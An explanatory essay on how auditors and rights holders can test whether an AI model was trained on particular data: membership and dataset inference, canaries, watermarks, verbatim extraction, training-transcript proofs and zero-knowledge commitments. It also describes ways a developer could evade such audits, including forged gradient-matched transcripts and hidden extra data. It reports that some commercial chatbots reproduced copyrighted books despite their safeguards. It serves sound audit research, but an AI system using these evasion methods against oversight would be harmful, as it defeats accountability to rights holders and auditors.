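| None of the publisher's articles is in the dataset | Search all of it for distinctive passages from every article | Paraphrased or translated copies |
| It contains no known abuse images | Match every image against the lists | Altered copies that the hashes fail to match |
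| It contains no personal information | No method can establish this; classifiers and people can estimate a minimum amount | Anything the classifier doesn't recognise |

An auditor who can see only part of the data, as at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, can still get useful results by combining the methods. Suppose the full dataset contains all 10,000 of the publisher's articles verbatim. A search of a random 10% of the documents should then find about 1,000 of them. If it found none, the dataset would almost certainly not contain all 10,000. But if the dataset contained only 20 of the articles, the search would miss all of them 12% of the time, and it would miss a single article 90% of the time. To show that the developer used none of the articles, the auditor has to search the whole dataset.

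### The dataset the auditor receives

All these checks can support a content claim but not a completeness claim, because they apply only to the dataset the developer hands over. A developer could delete the publisher's 10,000 articles the day before the audit, and even an exhaustive search would not find them.

The dataset an auditor examines can also differ from the training data without any dishonesty. CommonPool, like LAION-5B, is a table of links, so everyone who uses it has to download the images themselves. All the links worked when its creators built it in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of those in Hong and colleagues' sample had failed, because many images were gone and some websites had begun to block the download program. Two developers could therefore truthfully say that they trained on CommonPool even if they used noticeably different sets of images.

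An auditor should therefore ask for the developer's stored copy instead of downloading the dataset again. The auditor would still have to trust the developer's claim that it trained the model on that copy, unless the developer could cryptographically link the dataset to the model.

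## Testing from outside whether a model was trained on particular data

The publisher can query the finished model even though it can't see the developer's files. If a test shows that the model learned from the 10,000 articles, the training data included them or copies of them, even if an auditor didn't find them in the dataset the developer handed over.

Some tests use only the text a model produces, but most also use the probability it assigns to each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, but commercial services often withhold them.

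### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss on a text $x$ of $n$ tokens measures how badly it predicts them on average:

$$\ell(f,x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_f(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability that the model $f$ assigns to the actual next token. Training lowers the loss on the text it uses, so an unusually low loss on an article may be a sign that the model was trained on it. But the article may also be easy to predict, like a routine report of quarterly profits. Membership inference is an attempt to tell these two cases apart.

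Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the question with a thought experiment. The developer has collected a dataset that includes the article $x$. It flips a coin, and on heads it removes $x$ before training. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that the developer trained on the dataset without $x$, called $D_0$. The alternative, $H_1$, is that it trained on $D_1$, which contains $x$. The publisher chooses a statistic $s(f,x)$, such as the loss, and a rejection region $R$, such as all losses below some threshold. It accuses the developer if the statistic falls in $R$. The quality of the test depends on two rates:

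$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}[\,s(f,x) \in R\,] \qquad \text{TPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_1)}[\,s(f,x) \in R\,]$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of accusing a developer that did not train on the article, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of catching one that did. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so both rates are probabilities over all the models that training might have produced. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

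Some articles are easy to predict whether or not a model trained on them. Better statistics account for this by comparing how likely the observed loss is if the model trained on the article with how likely it is if the model didn't. To calculate them, the publisher needs to know how a model behaves when it hasn't trained on the article.

### What one document leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built a test model from OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair went into the training data. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with the chosen documents. The institute's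 released model had used the same data in the same order apart from those replacements, so it served as the model trained without the documents.

Most of the results come from 4,832 pairs that were new to the model. Training on a document once raised the probability the model gave to each of its tokens by about 2% relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly leaves a trace, but the size of the gain varied a lot between documents. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the documents that were not inserted, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A statistic adjusted for the noise in each document caught 8.8%. Without a second model to compare against, no test caught more than 1.6%, when guessing would catch 1%.

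If an auditor screened a million documents, 2,000 of which were in the training data, a test that flags 3.8% of training documents and about 1% of other documents would flag 76 of the 2,000 and about 9,980 of the rest. More than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

Some documents are easier to detect. The test caught 52% of short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for them. Repetition also helps a great deal:

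| Times the model saw a scientific paper | Share of papers caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Still, they suggest that an article reposted on eight websites would be much easier to detect than one that appeared only on the publisher's website.

### Why nobody knows the error rate for a commercial model

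Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove that a developer trained a production model on someone's data. The false positive rate in the formula above is a probability over models trained on $D_0$. To estimate it, the publisher would have to train models without its articles and see how often they fell in the rejection region. But the publisher doesn't know what else was in the developer's dataset or exactly how the developer trained the model, and it couldn't afford to train the models anyway. Unless the publisher can estimate that rate, the developer can always reply that its model would have behaved the same way without the articles.

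Researchers have tried to get round the problem in three ways, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them.

A publisher can estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on articles published after the developer finished collecting data and calculating the share it flags. But later articles mention later events, and their topics and style may have changed. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes how, when researchers split documents by date, a classifier can tell the two groups apart well without ever querying the model. Much of the success reported for membership inference on language models therefore came from the way researchers had built their test sets.

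The calculation would be wrong even if the style had not changed, because it estimates how often the test wrongly flags different articles, when the publisher needs to know how often the test would wrongly flag a given article across models that were not trained on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an article on which half of the models that never saw it have a loss of 0 and the other half have a loss of 1. Every other unseen article always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag the first article on half of those models, but a publisher checking the test on its later articles would estimate a false positive rate of zero.

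Another approach is to remove the differences between the two groups. Some researchers compared scientific papers posted in the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers couldn't tell them apart. This only works for material published close to the cutoff, and the cutoff may be unreliable. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after the official date. The developer may also have last crawled the publisher's site a year before the cutoff, in which case the publisher would be testing articles the developer never collected and leaving out the older ones it did.

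The third approach is to compare the published article with unpublished drafts, which the model can't have seen. Final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, so they may be easier for a model to predict even if it never trained on them. A deeper problem is that publishing an article changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A developer that removed every excerpt of the books from its data would still train on reviews, news and encyclopaedia pages about Harry Potter. Its model would assign the real text a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, and the test would wrongly indicate that it had trained on the books. The publisher's articles have the same effect on a smaller scale whenever other websites quote or summarise them.

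A developer in court could exploit these weaknesses without knowing how the publisher's test works. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) describe how the developer could find or generate new items very similar to the ones it is accused of using, then ask the judge to run the test on them. In their experiments with image classifiers, the false positive rate on such items was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They compare this to DNA evidence, where experts calculate the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant population group.

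Zhang and colleagues are right that the publisher can't quantify its chance of being wrong, so it shouldn't tell a court that the test is wrong only 1% of the time. A low loss still has some value as evidence. Rezaei and Liu accept that investigators could use membership inference to decide where to look further, and a publisher might use it to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

### Pooling weak signals: dataset inference

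The publisher would only need to show that the developer used its 10,000 articles as a group. Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed it in 2021 for models trained on labelled examples, and Maini and other colleagues adapted it to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). The publisher would supply the articles it suspects were used and a second set of similar texts that the developer can't have used. It would run many membership tests on every text and fit a linear regression on part of the data to learn how much weight to give each test. It would then use those weights to combine the scores for each remaining text, and compare the averages of the two sets. With 1,000 texts, the method distinguished the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, from held-out text of the same kind.

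Pooling works because random differences between documents average out while a consistent effect does not. If training shifts a document's score by $d$ standard deviations relative to its matched partner, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false positive rate is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2$$

Banaei and colleagues measured $d = 0.71$ with their near-perfect comparison model, which means the test needs 13 pairs. When they instead used an earlier public checkpoint (a copy saved before the final training stage) for comparison, $d$ fell to 0.27 and the test needed 87 pairs, still a tiny fraction of the publisher's archive.

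These numbers depend on having well-matched documents that the model did not train on. Banaei and colleagues had added many scientific papers to the training data, and the model also improved on papers outside that data, by more than the extra gain from training on a particular paper. When they tested groups of 13 unused papers against unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. A larger collection wouldn't help, because a mismatch between the two sets is as consistent as a real effect, so more documents would strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer.

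Results on audio follow the same pattern. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tested four models that generate sound or music. On three of them, tests of a single clip did little better than guessing. Dataset inference worked on all four with between 20 and 900 clips, though many musicians don't have 900 recordings. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioTrace*, tried to detect single recordings more accurately by having a model write questions about a recording and then analysing its answers. Their method would correctly pick out a recording the model had trained on from a pair about 60% of the time.

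Proboszcz and colleagues could make a fair comparison because the audio models came with known training and test sets drawn from the same source. They want developers to keep such test sets available for auditors. This would remove much of the difficulty if developers also kept the test sets out of later training. But a developer that denies using the publisher's articles has no reason to set some of them aside for testing.

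*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the missing comparison texts by computer. The publisher could then run the comparison, but would have to show that the model doesn't generally predict real journalism better than synthetic journalism. Generated texts also haven't been quoted all over the web, so the Harry Potter problem remains.

Every dataset contains accidental patterns, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in texts labelled "angry". *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) uses these patterns to test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. The researchers train one model on the suspect dataset alone, measure how strongly it links each keyword to each label, and check whether the model under investigation has similar links. On average, their method beat earlier ones on three text-classification tasks. But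 it needs access to the internals of the model under investigation, and two datasets with similar patterns could produce similar links. It also doesn't bound the risk of a false accusation, so it doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues' objection.

### Canaries

The publisher can avoid the problem by adding something random to its articles before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that attaches a random nine-digit number to each article. The site can put this string, called a canary, in the page's code, where readers won't see it.

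Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of $N$ possible canaries. The publisher draws one of them, $x$, uniformly at random and publishes it. After the model is released, the publisher computes its loss on each possible canary and ranks the canaries from lowest loss to highest. The publisher accuses the developer if the real canary has rank $k$ or better.

Now suppose the developer's training data was unaffected by which canary the publisher drew. The model $f$ would have been the same whatever the draw, and it puts at most $k$ of the $N$ strings in the top $k$ places. The chance that the publisher happened to draw one of those is at most $k/N$. This holds for every possible $f$, so it also holds on average over all the models that training might have produced:

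$$\text{FPR} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\big(\text{rank}(f,x,\mathcal{X}) \le k\big)\Big] \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The randomness that matters here comes from the publisher's own draw, so it doesn't need to train any models or know anything about the developer's dataset. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, from 000000000 to 999999999. If the publisher only makes an accusation when the real number ranks 1,000th or better, its false positive rate is at most

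$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Calculating a billion losses for each article would take a lot of compute. The publisher can instead draw 999,999 other numbers at random and accuse the developer only if the real number has the lowest loss of the million. This gives the same bound on the probability of a false accusation.

A data owner also has to account for how many tests it runs. If it tests for a separate number on each of 10,000 articles, the chance of at least one false accusation could be as high as 1%. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests controlling the share of flagged items that are false identifications, which suits an owner that wants to name particular articles.

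The bound holds only if the canaries are drawn at random. A publisher that picked its canaries after looking at the model could produce any result it wanted, so it should file a dated record of them with a third party before publication. The canaries should also be meaningless, so that people don't discuss them elsewhere as they do Harry Potter. If another site reposts an article with the canaries still in the page's code, the test can also detect training on the repost.

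A test with a low false positive rate can still miss developers who trained on the data. Banaei and colleagues' results for real documents suggest that a string the model saw once will often leave too little trace to detect. The publisher could put the same number on all 10,000 articles, so that the model is more likely to learn it, but the developer could then spot and delete it more easily. The publisher also can't use canaries to test for articles that are already online without them.

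### Marks in text and code

A data watermark extends this idea to the content itself. The owner prepares several versions of each item, publishes one at random and keeps the others secret. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RepoMark*, describe an earlier scheme with two versions, which would suit a newspaper. The publisher could write two equally good versions of a sentence in each article and flip a coin to choose between them. If the developer did not train on the articles, the published version should have the lower loss about half the time. Across 1,000 articles that means about 500. A score of 560 or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. (Other websites might quote the published sentence, so the publisher should choose one that nobody is likely to repeat.)

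RepoMark is for computer code. It picks a variable name to which a language model assigns a low probability and gathers $m$ alternative names with about the same probability. It then renames the variable to one of these at random. In one example, it renamed "task" to "thread". The code works as before, and a developer would have trouble spotting the change.

To test a model, an auditor ranks the published name against the alternatives at every marked place and adds up the ranks. If the developer did not train on the code, each rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to $m$. With 20 marks and 100 names each, the average total would then be 1,010, and about 5% of totals would be below 800. Accusing a developer only when the total is below 800 therefore gives a false positive rate of about 5%. The auditor can calculate the exact threshold for any number of marks.

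Qu and colleagues trained models on collections of code that included marked projects. With the false detection rate limited to 5%, their marking method, RepoMark, detected more than 90% of the marked projects, many of them small. The best alternative detected about 54%, and an ordinary membership test based only on loss detected 2.5%.

A 5% limit may be too loose for a court, even though, as Qu and colleagues point out, a copyright owner in a US civil case only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. If only one in 100 tested models had trained on a particular project, a test with these rates would be right in about 15% of its accusations. The auditor can choose a stricter limit, but the test will then miss more cases. RepoMark also requires the model's token probabilities, which Qu and colleagues expect a court would have to order a commercial developer to provide.

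Another kind of watermark uses a secret random key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner produces text that favours green ones. Models trained on enough of this text start to favour green words too. According to Zhang and colleagues, this preference can be detected when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. The publisher could not reach 5%, because its articles, at 1,000 tokens each, would make up only a millionth of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens.

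A watermark limits the rate of false accusations only if the test uses the random choice of watermark. *LexiMark* (2025) marks text by substituting words and reports statistically significant results with as few as six records. However, its test compares the marked records with records that the model did not train on, so the publisher would again need a well-matched set of unused articles.

### Long passages as evidence

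If a model completes one of the publisher's paragraphs word for word, the publisher may not need a subtle statistical test. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of extraction as sound evidence and give a rough bound for it. If the publisher tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts, and $|\mathcal{U}|$ continuations are about equally plausible, then

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

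If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is not evidence that it was trained on that sequence, because there is only one plausible continuation. But suppose a 50-token passage offers only two equally plausible choices at every token. There are then $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, plausible continuations, and the chance of producing the exact passage by luck in 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion.

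Some continuations are easier to guess than others, so the length of the reproduced text matters. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 that were written later. For continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single later passage behind the 0.04% turned out to be in the training data. A 10-token match therefore gives a publisher very little evidence that the model was trained on its text, while a 50-token match is much stronger evidence.

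Cooper and colleagues also measured how much of several books Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised. They divided each book into overlapping passages and calculated the probability that the model would continue each one exactly for 50 tokens. To set a threshold, they took a recent book by the same author, removed any older text quoted in it, and used the highest probability among its passages.

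| Book | Share of the text above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold, although it was in the training data too.

The comparison books are later data, and using later data is the first of the repairs that Zhang and colleagues reject. Reviewers and fans have quoted *The Hunger Games* for years, while its new companion novel had no such history when Meta trained the model. Quotations like these could explain a passage that scores barely above the threshold. A large part of a novel scoring 100,000 times higher is much harder to explain unless the training data contained the book or long extracts from it. Cooper and colleagues don't claim a specific false positive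 rate for the books, and they advise researchers to describe the comparison text they used.

A high score in this test doesn't mean that a user could extract the text from the model. The lowest probability thresholds were around $10^{-27}$. Producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, at 1,000 attempts a second, would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would be expected to reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if a few tokens were allowed to differ.

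Counting only exact copies can miss a lot of memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B had less than a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly, but a 41% chance of producing a version within five token edits.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce entire books almost word for word from a short prompt. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial systems in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). When asked directly to continue the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. Across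 the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book.

Harry Potter is one of the most copied texts on the web, so a model is far more likely to reproduce it word for word than a local news report that appeared on one website. A publisher checking whether a model was trained on its articles has the best chance of finding evidence if it tests the most widely reposted ones.

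### How evidence disappears

Developers can remove most of this evidence, often without meaning to. A program that extracts readable text from web pages will drop a canary hidden in the code. Developers also delete duplicates to save computing power and reduce memorisation, which also removes the repetition that makes articles detectable. Filters can stop a chatbot from reproducing long passages even if the model has memorised them, and most statistical tests cannot be run if the service does not reveal token probabilities.

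When Banaei and colleagues put their model through the full official process for turning a raw model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect survived, though individual documents became harder to identify. Some marks added to data are also durable. In *VICTOR*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added faint noise to 1% of the videos in a dataset and identified models trained on that dataset with up to 100% accuracy. Their results were only slightly worse when they processed the videos or interfered with the models to hide the marks.

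Rewriting the data is a more thorough way to evade detection. A developer could paraphrase every article, or train a generator on the collection and use only what it produces. *DIPBox* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found signs of simpler copying among brain-scan datasets on Hugging Face. One dataset, whose licence forbade commercial use and adaptations, shared many identical images with four others, but it had gone online after them and so may have been the copy. The study also made 320 altered versions of 16 datasets and compared them with the originals at several levels, from individual items to overall statistical patterns. In its experiments, avoiding detection made the data noticeably less useful for training or took much more computing. The study focused on small specialist datasets, where a close statistical match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A match is more likely to be coincidental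 with news articles, because another newspaper could cover the same events as the publisher in a similar style.

### A three-way conflict

Man (2026), in *DCS*, argues that these difficulties form a "copyright trilemma", in which no more than two of three conditions can hold at once. The work must be distinctive, since nobody can trace the effect of one ordinary landscape photograph among millions. The auditor must be able to observe enough of the model's behaviour. Finally, a good model should learn from its training data without exposing it. If a developer trains on a distinctive novel but prevents leaks, an auditor will find nothing, while a model in which the novel is easy to detect has a privacy problem.

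Man doesn't prove that the three conditions are incompatible, and two of them are matters of degree. A model can show a slight preference for the variable name "thread" without reproducing a line of anyone's code. The developer or a court can also decide how much an auditor can observe.

Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one item can affect a model, makes the conflict more precise. In its simplest form, with a privacy setting $\varepsilon$, every possible membership test for that item must satisfy

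$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR}$$

If a developer trains a model with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ for each article, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect at most 2.7% of real cases. This makes it nearly impossible to prove that the developer used any particular article. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups, because the limit for $n$ articles uses $n\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. It would give the developer almost no protection against a test of a publisher's 10,000 articles together, as long as the publisher had marked them in advance.

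Much of the evidence also fades during training. When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents early in training, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end. An auditor with checkpoints saved during training could look for the effect soon after each document was inserted, but only the developer can supply those checkpoints.

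## Proofs a developer can give about its training data

Suppose the developer truthfully says it never trained on the publisher's 10,000 articles. To support this claim, it can let an auditor search its dataset, but it also needs evidence that this dataset produced the model. It has to start collecting that evidence before training begins.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that lets a developer show an auditor what data a model was trained on. The developer claims that training on a dataset $D$ produced the weights $W$, and the auditor runs a series of tests on that claim. An honest developer should pass with high probability, and a developer that reports a false dataset should fail with high probability, even if it uses a great deal of computing power to deceive the auditor. Choi and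 colleagues' tests are weaker than the word "proof" suggests, because they are statistical and the researchers don't claim to have ruled out every way of cheating.

Proofs about training data grew out of proof of learning, which researchers proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model by having the developer show that it did the work of training. The scheme only had to resist cheats who spend less than the original training cost, because a thief with a stolen copy wants to fake the proof for less than that. Even so, others soon found ways around it. *OVIG* (2026), a later proposal for checking training runs, cites a critique titled "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think". A developer with something to hide in its data is harder to guard against than a thief, since it has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more to avoid a lawsuit.

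### The training transcript

Under Choi and colleagues' protocol, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript. This contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. Each checkpoint marks the end of a segment of the run. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

- **Faithfulness:** if the reported checkpoints could not have come from training on the reported data, the auditor can detect it.
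- **Uniqueness:** the developer can't find a second dataset that would honestly have led to the same final weights.

A developer that trained on the articles and then invented checkpoints for a run without them would violate faithfulness. A developer could violate uniqueness in a less obvious way, by reporting the final weights as its "random" starting weights and claiming that hardly any training was necessary. Re-running that transcript would still reproduce the model perfectly.

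The auditor re-runs only a few segments of the training run and checks the others with tests that need less computation, because a government that routinely repeated entire runs would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. A repeated run also wouldn't match the original exactly, because small differences in how hardware performs the arithmetic make two identical runs diverge.

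### Forged transcripts and the data order

Transcript forgery exploits the way training works. At each step, the batch $x_t$ affects the weights only through the gradient, the direction in which the algorithm shifts them. A forger looks for a different batch $x'_t$ with almost the same gradient at the same weights:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_t,\, x'_t} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_t,\, x_t}$$

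If $x_t$ contained some of the publisher's articles and $x'_t$ doesn't, the developer can report $x'_t$ instead. An auditor who re-runs the step gets nearly the same weights and may attribute the small difference to hardware. The developer can build $x'_t$ by adding slight noise to other data or by choosing and reordering items it already has. Choi and colleagues cite work that forged transcripts for small neural networks and used them to support false claims about the training set.

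To pick a suitable $x'_t$, the forger has to know $w_t$. Choi and colleagues take that knowledge away by making the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the dataset itself. The developer computes a random seed

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the items in the dataset, $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, $\circ$ joins strings together, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public algorithm turns $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the items.

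Suppose the publisher complains and the developer replaces the publisher's articles with harmless text that has matching gradients. The swap changes the hashes and therefore the seed, which determines the starting weights and the position of every item. The harmless text would then appear at a different point in the run, with different weights from those it was designed for. The auditor can recompute the seed and check statistically whether the reported checkpoints fit the resulting order.

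This defence assumes that nobody can find text that pushes the weights in a chosen direction wherever it appears in the training run. Choi and colleagues know of no way to find such text. The defence also doesn't work for models whose developers chose the order of the training data in some other way, which presumably includes most models already in use.

### Re-running segments

To check a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data reported for the segment, and compares the result $\hat{W}_i$ with the developer's next checkpoint $W_i$:

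$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

The error is the distance between the two runs' final weights, divided by the average distance the weights moved to reach them. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The auditor sets a tolerance above the error that hardware alone produces.

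Re-running is the most reliable of the tests, but it takes the most compute. It is more likely to detect extra data if the developer hid it across many segments. An auditor who re-runs two of 18 segments at random has a 76% chance of picking at least one with hidden data if the developer used nine segments to hide it, but an 11% chance if the developer used only one.

### What each checkpoint has just memorised

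The cheaper tests look for traces of memorisation while they are still fresh. Choi and colleagues measure how well a checkpoint $W$ has memorised an item $d$ by comparing its loss on $d$ with its average loss on validation data $D_v$, which the developer held out of training:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

If the average validation loss is 3.2 and the loss on $d$ is 3.0, then $\mathcal{M} = 0.2$. The seeded order also determines which items are held out, so the developer can't pick convenient ones.

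On average, a model's memorisation of a segment of training data peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then fades. An auditor who tabulates memorisation by segment and checkpoint should therefore see the highest values along the diagonal. A made-up checkpoint breaks the pattern because it was not trained on the segment claimed to precede it. The test needs only a small sample of each segment.

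The auditor can use the same effect to put an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer secretly skipped. The auditor calculates how much memorisation of each item rose between the checkpoints before and after the segment. It rises very little for validation items, since the model never trained on them. The auditor then finds the 10th percentile of the increases for validation items and counts how many of the claimed training items fall below it.

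Let $\kappa$ be the skipped fraction, and let $F$ stand for the share of a group that falls below that level. Skipped items should behave like validation items, so

$$F_{\text{claimed}} = (1-\kappa)\,F_{\text{trained}} + \kappa\,F_{\text{validation}} \ge \kappa\,F_{\text{validation}}$$

and therefore

$$\kappa \le \frac{F_{\text{claimed}}}{F_{\text{validation}}}$$

If 2% of the claimed items and 10% of the validation items are in the lowest tenth, the developer skipped at most about $0.02/0.10 = 20\%$ of the segment. It may have skipped nothing, because some items leave little trace even when the model trains on them. A high upper limit is a reason to re-run the segment.

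Skipping data matters to the publisher because a developer could use it to hide added data. If the developer replaced some of its licensed text with the publisher's articles, the segment would stay at its expected size, and the change in the weights might look normal.

### What the tests catch and what they miss

Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights). They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that the memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models.

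| Cheat | What the developer does | How the auditor can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Reports the start of one run and the end of another | The weights jump, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Fills the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints have not memorised their own segments |
| Subtraction | Skips some of the data it claims to have used | Too many claimed items fall in the lowest tenth |
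| Addition | Trains on undisclosed data as well | The weights change by an unusual amount, and a re-run doesn't match |

Checking the data order and running the memorisation tests on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% of the computing power used for training, if measuring a loss takes a third as much computing power as training on the same text. This estimate excludes re-running segments.

The publisher's concern is that a developer might secretly add data to the training set, and the protocol is weakest at detecting this. The memorisation tests can't find undisclosed data because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. In the experiments, adding 50% more web text to one segment, or 5% of computer code, changed the weights enough for the auditor to notice. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet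 detect copyright violations.

At 1,000 tokens each, the publisher's 10,000 articles would come to 10 million tokens, or about 2% of one segment of the GPT-2 run. In a commercial run of 10 trillion tokens with 100 checkpoints, they would make up 0.01% of a segment. To detect them, an auditor would have to re-run the right segment and then distinguish the articles' effect from hardware noise. An auditor could use the protocol to catch a developer that concealed a large part of its training data, which no dataset search can do, but not to confirm that the developer left out these articles.

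It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The data is generated during the run, so the developer can't compute a seed from it in advance. Many chatbot developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

Verification raises a secrecy problem because the auditor sees the data, the code and the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would hand over only hashes beforehand. The auditor also needs hardware capable of re-running a segment. An auditor without it could ask the developer to re-run the segment and save checkpoints at closer intervals, repeating this until the pieces are small enough to check.

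### Committing to hidden data

A developer that refuses to show its data to anyone can still publish a commitment to it. The commitment is binding, which means the developer can't later swap in another dataset, and hiding, which means nobody can work out the data from it. An ordinary hash of each article would be binding but not fully hiding, because a publisher could hash its own articles and look for matches. To prevent this, developers mix a secret random number into each commitment.

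A developer can also arrange hashes in a tree, computing each one from the two below it, so that a single value at the top commits the developer to everything underneath. To show that a given document is one of a billion in the tree, the developer needs to reveal only about 30 hashes.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further. With one, the developer can show that a calculation on committed data gave a certain result, and reveal nothing else about the data. The developer first rewrites the calculation as equations between whole numbers. Suppose a step in training divides $a$ by $c$ and rounds to the nearest whole number $b$. The developer shows that it knows a remainder $r$, at least 0 and less than $2c$, for which

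$$2a + c = 2c \cdot b + r$$

For $a = 17$ and $c = 5$, $b = 3$ works because $39 = 30 + 9$, and the remainder, 9, is in the permitted range. No other $b$ leaves a remainder in that range. A training run has an enormous number of such steps.

The proof system combines the equations into polynomials, which match only if all the equations hold. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so the auditor only has to compare them at one random point. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of about $2^{254}$ possible points. With a degree of a million, a false calculation would pass such a check with a probability below $2^{-234}$. Checking a proof can therefore take milliseconds even when producing it takes hours.

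### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a protocol that applies these tools to training. The protocol has a training stage and an audit stage.

In the training stage, the developer publishes a commitment to each item in its dataset and uses public random numbers to fix the items' order. It then trains the model, produces a proof for every training step, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the finished weights. Anyone can then check that the hidden weights came from training on the hidden dataset.

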